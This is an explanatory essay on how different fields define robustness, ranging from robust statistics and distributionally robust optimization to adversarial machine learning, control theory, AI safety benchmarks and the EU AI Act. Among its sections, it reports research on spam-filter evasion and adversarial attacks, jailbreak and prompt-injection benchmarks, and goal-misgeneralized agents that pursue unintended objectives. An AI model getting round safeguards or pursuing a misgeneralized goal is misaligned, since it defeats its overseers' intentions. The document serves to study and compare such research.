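The conflict over data is easier to see, because the two approaches can lead to opposite decisions from the same five numbers. Suppose a repair company wants to build a depot for five customers along a straight road, and its records place them at kilometers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100.

The median, 2, minimizes the average distance to the customers. The mean, 21.2, minimizes the average squared distance. The location that minimizes the largest distance is 50, halfway between the two ends.

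A robust statistician would be suspicious of the 100. If someone typed 100 instead of 1.00, the company should build near the other customers, and the median does this without anyone having to find the mistake. Someone who uses distributionally robust optimization would instead worry about customers who are expensive to reach. This method considers a set *B* of distributions near the observed one and solves

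min over *θ* of max over *Q* in *B* of E[loss(*θ*, *x*)],

where *θ* is the decision and the average E is over values of *x* drawn from *Q*. If *B* allows any of the five locations to become the source of all future calls, the best depot is at 50.

Each choice works badly in the situation the other was meant for:

| Depot | Average distance if the 100 should have been 1 | Average distance if all future calls come from 100 |
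|---|---|---|
| 2 (median) | 1 km | 98 km |
| 21.2 (mean) | 19.8 km | 78.8 km |
| 50 (smallest maximum) | 48.6 km | 50 km |

The worst-case optimum of 50 depends on a very large perturbation set. If any customer's share of future calls can reach 60%, the best location is 50, because most calls could then come from the far end of the road. If no share can exceed 40%, the worst-case average distance is lowest at 2, the same as the median. Optimizing for the worst case therefore does not always move the location toward the most extreme observation.

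According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the term "distributional robustness" comes from robust statistics. Distributionally robust optimization therefore took its name from an older field whose advice it can reverse. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, complained that the term was widely used without a quantitative definition and that its only basis was the min-max formula.

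### Before the decision or after it

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, attribute the disagreement to timing. In robust statistics, the data are corrupted before the decision. The statistician sees the corrupted data, can try to repair them, and wants an answer that suits the uncorrupted population. In distributionally robust optimization, the data are sound, but the population may change after the decision, when it is too late to respond. Huber's game against nature was also a worst-case problem, but nature could only contaminate the data, not change the center he was trying to estimate.

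The optimizer takes the minimum over decisions of the *maximum* over distributions. Robust statistics can often be written with a *minimum* over distributions instead, which means choosing the most favorable repair of the data.

Suppose both approaches use squared distance and may leave out any one of the five customers, weighting the other four equally. The optimistic approach leaves out the customer at 100, since this gives the smallest loss, and puts the depot at 1.5. The pessimistic approach leaves out the customer at 3, who is the easiest to serve, and puts the depot at 25.75, the mean of 0, 1, 2 and 100. The two approaches therefore move the depot in opposite directions from the ordinary mean of 21.2, even though they use the same data, loss and set of permitted changes.

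Blanchet and colleagues also describe a result by Jiang and Xie that recovers the median itself. The method minimizes a weighted sum of squared distances over both the location and the weights, which can be any positive numbers whose reciprocals add up to *n*², where *n* is the number of observations. For a given location, the weights that make the sum smallest are inversely proportional to distance. With the depot at 2, the customer at 100 gets 1/98 as much weight as each of the customers at 1 and 3. With these weights, the sum equals the square of the total distance, divided by *n*², so the location that minimizes it is the median.

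Timing can't be the whole explanation. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, study data that an adversary has corrupted before the decision, and find that the usual worst-case method still gives more weight to observations with high losses. They attribute this to the method making no assumptions about the true distribution. If customers could be anywhere, a careful decision maker can't tell that the 100 is an error and has to allow for it. If the road is endless and even 1% of calls might come from an arbitrary place, the worst-case average distance is infinite wherever the company builds.

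The conflict eases once the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution of the good data. If customers' positions follow a bell curve of known width around an unknown center, a customer 97 kilometers from the next one may be implausible enough to dismiss. Chan and colleagues restrict the worst-case set to distributions of the assumed shape. For a class of shapes that includes the bell curve, they prove that the resulting range of possible centers is never wider than one based on Huber's estimator. They also object to the optimistic formula, which happens to reproduce some trusted robust estimators. They consider it the opposite of a robust method because nothing in the formula explains why it should protect against an adversary.

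To discount the 100, then, the company needs reasons from outside the five numbers to think both that its records contain errors and that real customers don't live that far away.

### Bad records and a changing world

Real problems often combine outliers with a shift between training and test data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, applied distributionally robust optimization to large machine learning tasks in which the test data came from only part of the population in the training data. The method performed relatively poorly, and its results were severely unstable. They identified outliers in the training data as one direct cause, since a method that concentrates on the examples with the highest loss will also concentrate on errors in the data.

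Their remedy adds an optimistic step to the pessimistic method. It sets aside a small share of the training data, chosen to make the worst-case loss on the rest as low as possible, and then optimizes for that worst case. For the depot, setting aside one customer in five removes the one at kilometer 100, and the location that minimizes the largest remaining distance is kilometer 1.5. In their experiments on large datasets, this method improved performance and stability. However, the company would ignore a real customer at kilometer 100, as it would if it used the median.

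This method changes how much each observation counts but not its value, so it doesn't protect against small movements of all the observations. If every customer moves by 100 meters, all five positions change, but the average movement is 0.1 km. If one customer moves from 3 km to 100 km, the other four positions stay the same, but the average movement is 19.4 km. The Wasserstein distance measures such movement by combining how much of the data moves with how far it moves. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) uses a version of this distance that can disregard a share of the data as outliers, so it can handle a few extreme values and many small shifts together.

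*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) finds weaknesses in both combinations. As the expected change in the world shrinks to zero, a combined method should reduce to ordinary robust statistics, but the 2021 method's guarantees do not reduce to the classical ones. For some versions of the outlier-robust Wasserstein distance, the approach based on it can't express even the basic task of estimating a mean from contaminated data. As the allowed change shrinks, this approach tends toward a measure of risk that is sensitive to outliers. The 2025 paper proposes two separate limits, one on how much of the training data may be corrupt and one on how far future data may depart from the true population.

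## Whether the split has held back safety research

The conflicts over learned controllers and imperfect data show that people can go wrong when they mistake one field's definition of robustness for another's. They do not show that research on safe AI would have gone faster with a shared definition. If the split did slow researchers down, it probably left at least one of these traces in the literature:

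- Rediscovery: researchers present as new something that another field already knew, and don't credit it.
- Wrong transfer: researchers apply a definition or result to a problem it doesn't suit.
- Incomparable measurements: two results share a name but measure different things, so nobody can tell whether systems are improving.

Researchers have documented cases of all three, although different definitions were not always the cause.

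### Spam filters came first

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on attacks against machine learning to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could get past a learned filter. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek took up the same problem soon afterward. Biggio and Roli object to the common belief that this research began in 2014, in response to Szegedy and colleagues.

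The filters they studied were linear, so they added up a weight for each word in a message. Suppose four suspicious words have weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the filter blocks any message that scores above 3.5. A message with all four words scores 8. If the spammer misspells the first word, the score falls to 3 and the message gets through. Before 2010, researchers had already proposed spreading the weights more evenly. If each word has a weight of 2, the message still scores 8, but the spammer has to misspell three words to get it through.

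In 2013 Biggio and colleagues attacked nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, by following the gradient of the classifier's score. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they produced handwritten digits that a classifier got wrong. They also showed how to attack a classifier without knowing it fully, by training a substitute on similar data and designing the attack against that. They found that the attack was very likely to work on the original.

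Deep learning researchers later rediscovered some of these methods. Distillation, a defense for neural networks, failed against attacks designed on a substitute network. Biggio and Roli consider this use of a substitute essentially the idea from 2013. Researchers also reinvented attacks that repeatedly move the input along the gradient and then bring it back within the permitted changes.

Biggio and Roli have a personal interest in who gets the credit, but the publication dates support them. Szegedy and colleagues, who were studying which features a network relies on, still found something new. A reader can see every altered word in a spam email, so the earlier research gave little reason to expect that invisible changes would be enough to fool a classifier.

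Different definitions probably did not cause the rediscovery either. Both groups wanted a model to keep labeling an input correctly after an attacker changed it. The earlier group called such attacks "evasion" and the later group called them "adversarial examples", so people searching for the newer term may have missed the older work. The newer field also grew quickly, with more than 150 papers in two years. Its researchers sometimes overlooked work even in their own field, since many of the defenses they proposed failed against existing standard attacks.

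### The smallest change and the most damaging one

Biggio and Roli also describe a definition that spread to a purpose it didn't suit. Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest change that alters a label is a sensible way to study how sensitive a network is. Other researchers came to assume that an attack should always be as small as possible, even in tests of security. But an attacker who can change a picture by a certain amount has no reason to stop as soon as the label changes. Biggio and Roli therefore look for the altered input *x*′ that

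maximizes *f*ₗ(*x*′) − *f*ₖ(*x*′) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*ₘₐₓ.

Here *f*ₖ is the classifier's score for the correct class, *f*ₗ is its highest score for any other class, and *d*ₘₐₓ is the largest change the attacker can make. The tester repeats the attack with larger and larger limits and plots how accuracy falls.

Biggio and colleagues added a defense to a robot's vision system that recognized 28 kinds of objects. The defense rejected inputs too far from the training data, but it worked only against small changes to the pictures, so a test that used only small changes would have made it look effective. With larger changes, the network's internal representation of the altered picture became indistinguishable from that of the class the attacker had chosen, though the picture still looked nothing like that class.

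People can also make this kind of mistake within a single field. In 2013 the computer security researchers Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of files. They guessed that the detector's nonlinearity protected it. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and they later used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

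A clearer case of wrong transfer between fields comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers borrowed control theory's opponent but not its stability requirement. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the resulting failure only on linear problems.

### A paper changes its title

The word "robustness" has also caused trouble within AI safety research. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still skillfully avoiding enemies and obstacles. They first called this an "objective robustness failure" and originally titled the paper *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

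They explain the change only in a footnote, where they write that they adopted the new term from another paper. But when they first presented the results, they wrote that they were not completely satisfied with their terminology. They hoped that clearer terms would help close the gap between AI safety researchers and the wider machine learning community, which already knew about the usual failures of robustness.

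The old vocabulary separated the robustness of an agent's objective from the robustness of its capabilities. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, calls an agent capability robust if it "performs well on its behavioral objective" even outside its training conditions. The behavioral objective is whatever the agent appears to be pursuing. A reader objected that nobody had said what counts as performing well, and that no agent can do well under every possible change. The definition therefore lacks both a tolerance and a perturbation set.

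Another problem is that if an observer infers the objective from everything the agent does, an agent that keeps bumping into a wall appears to want to bump into walls. Such an agent could never fail at its own objective, so it would always count as capability robust.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term in its title and illustrated it with an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, the agent could follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. A test that checks only whether performance drops would count both as robustness failures. But an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero, whereas this one used its skill to follow the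 wrong partner and scored much worse.

The new term makes this distinction clearer, but it did not entirely replace the old one. Shah and colleagues still describe goal misgeneralization as "a specific form of robustness failure", and the 2022 conference abstract of the renamed paper uses "robustness failure" where another version has "generalization failure".

The episode shows that safety researchers found the word inadequate, but it doesn't show that the word delayed their work. The results of the coin experiment are just as informative under either title. The most useful one is that placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

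### Fifty-three studies and few definitions

The evidence on measurement is stronger. In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) examined 53 studies of how networks cope with altered pictures when there is no attacker. They found formal mathematical definitions of robustness "largely absent". Computer vision researchers used the word for accuracy on ordinary test pictures, accuracy on altered pictures, generalization to new domains, and resistance to attacks. The review's search terms didn't mention attacks, yet nearly half of the studies it excluded were about attacks alone.

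Even studies on the same topic measured robustness differently. Among those on image classification, 28 reported plain accuracy, seven compared a network's errors with those of AlexNet, and two divided accuracy on altered pictures by accuracy on clean ones. Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the measure used.

The studies also differed in their training data. In 18 of them, it included altered pictures, and in ten of those, the alterations seemed to match the ones in the test. A good score in those ten doesn't show that the network can handle kinds of alteration it wasn't trained on.

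Using the single word "robustness" for all this can mislead. In one study, researchers added a component to a network that imitates the early stages of vision in primates. Removing either the component's filters for fine detail or the random noise it added made the network more robust to corrupted pictures but less robust to attacks. Someone could truthfully describe either change as improving or reducing robustness.

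Drenkow and colleagues searched only for computer vision work published up to July 2021, so their findings are more about confusion within deep learning than between deep learning and older fields.

### Opposite results under one name

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety tests measure anything beyond general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics and reading, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by this score and their ranking on each safety test. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

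The tests they grouped under adversarial robustness gave very different results:

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Questions with typos, replaced words and other alterations | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar alterations, optimized against newer models | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
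| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |
| GCG | Added text found by a gradient-based search | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Small pixel changes found by following the gradient | −41.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so ANLI and ImageNet-A rank models much as an ordinary capability test would. The alterations in AdvGLUE also made little difference to its correlation, which was 61.7% for the unaltered questions. A developer could raise these scores just by training a larger model and report this as progress on adversarial robustness, although the model might resist jailbreaks no better than before.

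Ren and colleagues warn of the "jangle fallacy", the belief that two things differ because they have different names. Their table also illustrates what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, which is believing that two things are the same because they share a name. They note that early research on corrupted images used measures that controlled for general capability, but later studies moved away from them.

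These correlations describe a particular group of models and may not last. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' own summary, notes that one test of truthfulness became more closely tied to capability as models improved. A commenter there suggested measuring how much a safety score rises with capability, rather than how closely the two are correlated. If each more capable model scored only a hundredth of a point higher on safety, the rankings would match perfectly, but the gain would be too small to present as progress. More capable models also tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, so a correlation partly reflects their developers' choices.

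Another reason for caution is that correlations found in a few models may not hold in a larger sample. In later work, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. One measure of how well a model recognizes harmless behavior had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge in the first nine models, but only 0.16 in 20. This measure also seemed to conflict with refusing harmful tasks in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 in 18. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is only slightly larger.

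Wang and colleagues also found that a model can look safe on one benchmark and unsafe on another. Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B was the least likely to complete harmful tasks but the second worst at resisting instructions an attacker had hidden in the material it was working with. On a benchmark that asks models to identify unsafe behavior, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

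*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently, and sometimes two tests with the same kind of scoring agreed better than two tests of the same property. A narrower concept can give more consistent results. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses Ren and colleagues' data and finds that the three jailbreak tests clearly agree with one another, while many of the other tests it compares hardly agree.

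This is good evidence that people cannot compare safety scores by their names. It is weak evidence against separate definitions in statistics, control and machine learning, because all these benchmarks come from machine learning. Even if the fields shared a definition, a test on difficult photographs would still measure something different from a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

### Different definitions for different purposes

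Wang and colleagues expected the agent benchmarks to disagree because they measure different behavior, and they don't consider any benchmark invalid for disagreeing. The mistake is to use one benchmark's score in place of another's. The same argument applies to whole fields. An engineer who needs an aircraft to stay stable and a statistician who needs to ignore a typing error have different problems, and a definition broad enough for both would have to leave out what makes each field's own definition useful.

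*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) attributes one part of the split to the settings in which the two fields developed. Reinforcement learning developed in computer simulations, where a failed trial does little harm, while control theory developed for physical systems. Control theorists therefore usually expect a new method to come with a mathematical guarantee of safety or stability. The paper also describes a recent convergence, with control engineers increasingly using learned components and reinforcement learning researchers beginning to work on safety in physical systems.

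Ideas have also crossed between fields that kept their own definitions. Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor proved that a form of robust optimization is equivalent to regularization, a standard machine learning technique that penalizes large weights. Suppose a linear classifier gives an input *x* the score *w*·*x* + *b*, which should be positive if the label *y* is 1 and negative if *y* is −1. Its loss on that input is

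max(0, 1 − *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*)).

An imaginary opponent can now move the training points, as long as the distances add up to no more than *c*. Moving a point by a distance *r* changes its score by at most *r*‖*w*‖, so the opponent can increase the total loss by at most *c*‖*w*‖. If no choice of weights separates the two classes perfectly, at least one point is always on the wrong side or on the boundary. By spending the whole budget on that point, the opponent achieves the maximum. Therefore

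worst total loss = ordinary total loss + *c*‖*w*‖.

If the weights have a length of 5 and the opponent's budget is 0.2, the worst case adds exactly 1 to the loss. The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large weights, which people already used to keep classifiers from fitting their training data too closely. The penalty also protects against an opponent with a limited budget.

The appropriate penalty depends on how the opponent's changes are measured. If the budget limits the sum of the changes to all the words in an email, the penalty becomes *c* times the largest single weight. Reducing that penalty spreads the weights more evenly, which spam researchers had already recommended by intuition. Biggio and Roli report that they used a result of this kind, a theorem about a different definition of robustness from their own, to design a defense for linear classifiers that could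 significantly outperform the intuitive versions.

Control theory has similarly contributed to the study of neural networks. Its methods can bound a network's sensitivity more tightly than multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of its layers. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of *x* by adding the outputs of two units, one that passes on *x* when *x* is positive and one that passes on −*x* when *x* is negative. The weights before and after the units each have a Lipschitz bound of √2, so multiplying them gives a bound of 2, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1.

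Control engineers have long analyzed components whose exact behavior is unknown but whose slope stays within a known range. In this network, each unit has a slope between 0 and 1, and the slope of the whole network is the first unit's slope minus the second's, so it must be between −1 and 1, which gives the correct limit. Control researchers now study entire feedback loops that contain neural networks, as in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). Peter Seiler, who co-wrote it, works on combining robust control with learning-based methods.

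Reinforcement learning has adopted other tools from control theory. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* mentions model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, and Lyapunov functions, which decrease as a system settles and can therefore be used to prove that it is stable. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) discusses safety filters that are based on model predictive control and already help keep some AI systems safe. But it warns that such methods do not transfer easily to AI in general, because they require an explicit mathematical description of the system. Engineers can write approximate equations for a drone, but nobody has comparable equations for a language model and the people who use it, and agreeing on a definition of robustness would not provide them.

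### Who works with whom

Individual examples can support either side, so counts of citations or joint papers would be more informative. No study seems to have made such counts across the fields that define robustness differently. The closest studies cover other divisions.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship among 4,564 researchers who each contributed to more than one paper. It examines the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, so it can't show whether control theorists work with machine learning researchers, but its method would suit that question. The study uses joint papers because a citation can be a poor sign that a researcher has engaged with the cited work.

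*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps which terms appear together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers. The terms form four clusters, including one mainly about controlling agents safely in uncertain environments and one about machine learning methods such as neural networks. These clusters are consistent with separate research communities, but people can use different terms and still read each other's papers. The map also doesn't show whether two papers that use "robust" use it in the same sense.

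Deep learning researchers reinvented some known attacks, and tests with the same name can measure different properties. Both findings are documented, but it is only an inference that the split between fields delayed safer AI. Testing that inference would require evidence that researchers lacked a method they needed, that another field already had it, and that a different meaning of "robust" kept them from finding it. The rediscovered attacks meet the first two conditions but probably not the third, because both groups of researchers defined "robust" in nearly the same way.

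## How standards and laws define robustness

Researchers can choose a definition of robustness that suits their problem, but a company that sells an AI product has to work with definitions written by regulators and standards committees. Suppose a company has trained a neural network to flag chest X-rays that may show tuberculosis, so that a radiologist reads those first. It wants to sell this classifier in the European Union and the United States.

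In Europe, the main text is the AI Act, a 2024 law whose duties mostly apply to high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI medical devices automatically count as high-risk, except for a narrow group that their makers may certify themselves.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the company may sell the classifier. Its regulation on triage software for medical images requires enough test cases to estimate performance separately for important groups of patients and different ways of taking the images. This tests robustness to different patients and machines, even if the regulation doesn't use that word. The company can also use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

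### Any circumstances, or a variety of them

Many technical standards on AI come from ISO and IEC, two international bodies that publish jointly on information technology. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), better known as 22989, provides a common vocabulary for AI and defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". The NIST framework instead uses a definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness also published in 2022. There, robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances".

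Read literally, "any circumstances" is a worst-case claim with an unlimited perturbation set, so a single failure disproves it. No classifier can satisfy it, because a broken detector can produce a uniformly gray image, which contains no information about the patient and which nobody could classify reliably.

"A variety of circumstances" is too easy to satisfy. A classifier that works with three kinds of X-ray machine meets this condition even if it fails with a fourth. The company could even choose the circumstances after seeing the results. Neither definition specifies how much performance may drop. Taken literally, maintaining a level of performance allows no drop, but most classifiers get at least slightly worse on noisy images.

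The NIST framework extends its borrowed definition of robustness to uses that nobody anticipated, and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should minimize potential harm to people. A classifier that flagged the gray image as unusable and sent it to a radiologist would meet that aim without maintaining its performance.

ISO/IEC does not require makers to meet the word "any" in the definition of robustness literally either. In a draft of the third part of its 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025) describes the definition as a general goal that covers several related properties. The draft requires the maker to specify what the network should withstand.

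### A threshold that the maker chooses

The draft concerns statistical testing. The maker first describes the domain, the inputs the network is supposed to handle. In-domain robustness covers unusual conditions within that domain. For a system that recognizes German as spoken in Germany, the draft's examples include background noise and English technical terms. Out-of-domain robustness covers inputs outside the domain, such as Austrian German. For the X-ray classifier, an image of a patient who moved slightly would be an in-domain test. X-rays of children would be an out-of-domain test if the maker designed the product for adults.

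The maker then measures performance with and without each perturbation, and under meaningful combinations of perturbations. Testing combinations would have shown that the heating controller, which tolerated a stronger heater and a late reading separately, could not tolerate both at once.

In the basic version of the test, a network counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold. The maker sets this threshold beforehand and has to justify it, but the draft gives no number. If a classifier detects 92% of tuberculosis cases normally and 85% with a new machine, it passes with a limit of ten points and fails with a limit of five. The rule can also favor a worse product, since a classifier that falls from 80% to 77% passes the five-point limit but misses more patients on both machines.

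The choice of performance measure matters as much as the threshold. Medical researchers often use AUROC, the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Suppose a classifier flags everyone who scores above 0.50. Four sick patients score 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60, and four healthy ones score between 0.25 and 0.40. If a new machine lowers every score by 0.20, the sick patients still rank above the healthy ones, so the AUROC stays at 100%. But the classifier now flags only two of the four sick patients.

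Performance can change even if the network classifies every image exactly as before. ISO/IEC gives the example of a speech system designed for equal numbers of men and women when 80% of the speakers are men. Suppose the X-ray classifier is right about 95% of images from fixed machines and 85% of images from portable ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right 90% of the time. In a hospital where 80% of images come from portable machines, this falls to 87%. Under the draft, this drop would be a robustness concern, but a test that alters individual images and compares the answers would not detect it.

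The terms for more specific properties also cause confusion. In the draft, stability means that the output does not change under a stated perturbation. In a guide to robustness, AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, uses the word for how much the output may change. Control engineers call a loop stable if errors die out. The draft and the guide also use "sensitivity" for how much the output may vary with the input. Sensitivity in this sense should usually be low, whereas radiologists want it to be high because they use the word for the share of sick patients that a test detects.

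### Tests and proofs

Testing cannot establish a worst-case claim. If the company tests 300 randomly altered X-rays and finds no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The British standards body BSI notes that a network's performance on some inputs may not represent its performance on others, and that there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

Part 2 of the series (ISO/IEC, 2023) therefore covers formal methods, which require the maker to state precisely how the output may respond to a perturbation. In statistical testing, the choice of test images can settle this implicitly. If the company collects X-rays from a new machine and has doctors label them, it doesn't need to describe mathematically how the machines differ, but it gets no guarantee about the images it didn't collect.

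The Spanish guide distinguishes local robustness from global robustness, which concerns every input in a valid range. In its example of local robustness, a picture of a car should still be classified as a car after a five-degree rotation. AESIA advises makers of high-risk systems to verify both kinds. This is probably unrealistic for an X-ray classifier, since even the best verification programs run out of time on some local problems.

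The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that its statistical methods give no guarantee. It recommends some of them only for comparing networks, not for deciding whether one network is robust enough. It also lists low entropy, meaning low uncertainty in a network's answers, as a possible sign of robustness. This is doubtful, because a classifier that was 99% sure of the wrong answer for every image from a new machine would also have low entropy.

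### What Article 15 requires

Unlike the above, Article 15 of the AI Act will be binding on the company in Europe. It requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its lifecycle. The Act doesn't define robustness or set a minimum level. It leaves the Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

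The fourth paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, contrast this demand with the "appropriate" level in the first paragraph. An appropriate level allows the company to stop when the remaining risk is acceptable. "As resilient as possible" could require further improvement even if it reduces accuracy, which the same article also protects. Adversarial training, for instance, tends to improve resilience but reduce accuracy.

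It is also unclear how distribution shift fits the wording. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a new X-ray machine, which may work perfectly and so is hard to call an error or a fault. The term "inconsistencies" might cover the difference between old and new images. Recital 75, part of the Act's introductory explanation, also mentions "unexpected situations", but recitals help interpret a law and do not create duties of their own.

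Article 15 suggests redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. The company could install a second classifier, but a copy trained on the same X-rays would probably fail on the same patients, much as both computers on Ariane 5 failed together. The company could also have the system stop and alert a radiologist when an image seems unlike those it was trained on.

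Makers of systems that continue to learn after sale must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls "feedback loops". If the classifier missed tuberculosis in a certain group of patients and later learned from records based on its own answers, it could repeat the mistake. The Act lists feedback only as a danger, whereas control engineers also use it to make systems robust.

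Article 15's fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, data poisoning and attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how a system works. Nolte and colleagues therefore place such attacks under cybersecurity, although machine learning researchers usually call resistance to them robustness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also uses "robustness" when discussing misuse, explaining that under Article 15 it means continuing to work as intended when people deliberately try to get around safeguards. The ISO/IEC draft puts adversarial examples under in-domain robustness. Neither the Act's robustness paragraph nor its cybersecurity paragraph clearly covers a hospital employee who is allowed to handle X-rays but alters them to obtain extra payments.

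Some publications have tried to turn the article into practical tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, and deliberately causing faults under realistic conditions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a checklist, whose cybersecurity questions include which indicators the provider chose and which threshold it considers appropriate. A company could answer every such question without knowing whether a regulator would accept its choices.

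The Spanish guide is more specific about procedure. In one of its examples, a system detects false complaints, and the most serious mistake is to reject a true one. The tester creates variants of each complaint by randomly changing 5% of its words and checks how this affects the classification. Ten random changes to a 200-word complaint could turn a sentence into nonsense or reverse its meaning, in which case a different answer might be correct. This tests resistance to noise more than resistance to the different ways real people might describe the same event.

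### Two medical classifiers, two kinds of test

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that makers cannot work out what to test from a general definition of robustness. In their view, the right target and perturbations depend on the purpose, the data and the type of model.

Two published studies tested neural networks that detect disease in images. One network looked for kidney cancer in pictures of tissue samples, and its developers tested it with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on other images from that hospital and on American ones. Both studies compared AUROC on the original kind of image with AUROC on the attacked or American images. Neither result shows how the network would have done on the other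 study's test. The phrase "robust medical image classifier" could describe either product, so it wouldn't tell a hospital which kind of change the product had been tested on.

Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to supply shared principles and terms, and more specific standards to list the relevant perturbations for each field. They propose a public collection of tests to which companies could add new methods. The EU's request for standards supports their position, since the EU asks there for at least a range of technical options for makers to choose from. But the Commission's research center wants a small number of general standards, with extra ones for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. It also expects the general standards to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

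For the X-ray company, a specific standard would be much more useful. It could require tests on several makes of machine, on portable and fixed equipment, and on patients from countries with high and low rates of tuberculosis. The practical objection is that committees would have to write many such standards, and they have not yet finished the general one.

### The missing European standard

The company has a strong reason to want a European standard. If it follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that its product meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Without one, the company has to make its own case that its level of robustness is appropriate.

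European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards, and then a second deadline in August 2025. The only harmonised standard for high-risk systems at that point, EN 18286, was on quality management. It covers how a company organizes its work but doesn't specify how far a classifier's performance may drop.

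Plans for the robustness standard have also changed. In December 2025, the Spanish guide still expected one document, prEN 18229-2, to cover both accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists that number as a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu lists accuracy as Part 4, and robustness has become Part 5. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's project page, gives the starting date for Part 5 as August 4, 2026, two days after the Act generally begins to apply. A separate draft on cybersecurity, CEN's *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026. If the final documents keep this division, the company may have to report resistance to noise under one standard and resistance to adversarial examples under another.

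The delay contributed to a change in the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including the X-ray classifier. The industry association MedTech Europe notes that makers of medical devices will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the existing device rules. But a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to a different section of the Act's annex, so that the Act would apply to them only in part, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

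Outsiders also find it hard to follow the process. Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright restricts access to the standards, so researchers often use other definitions. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

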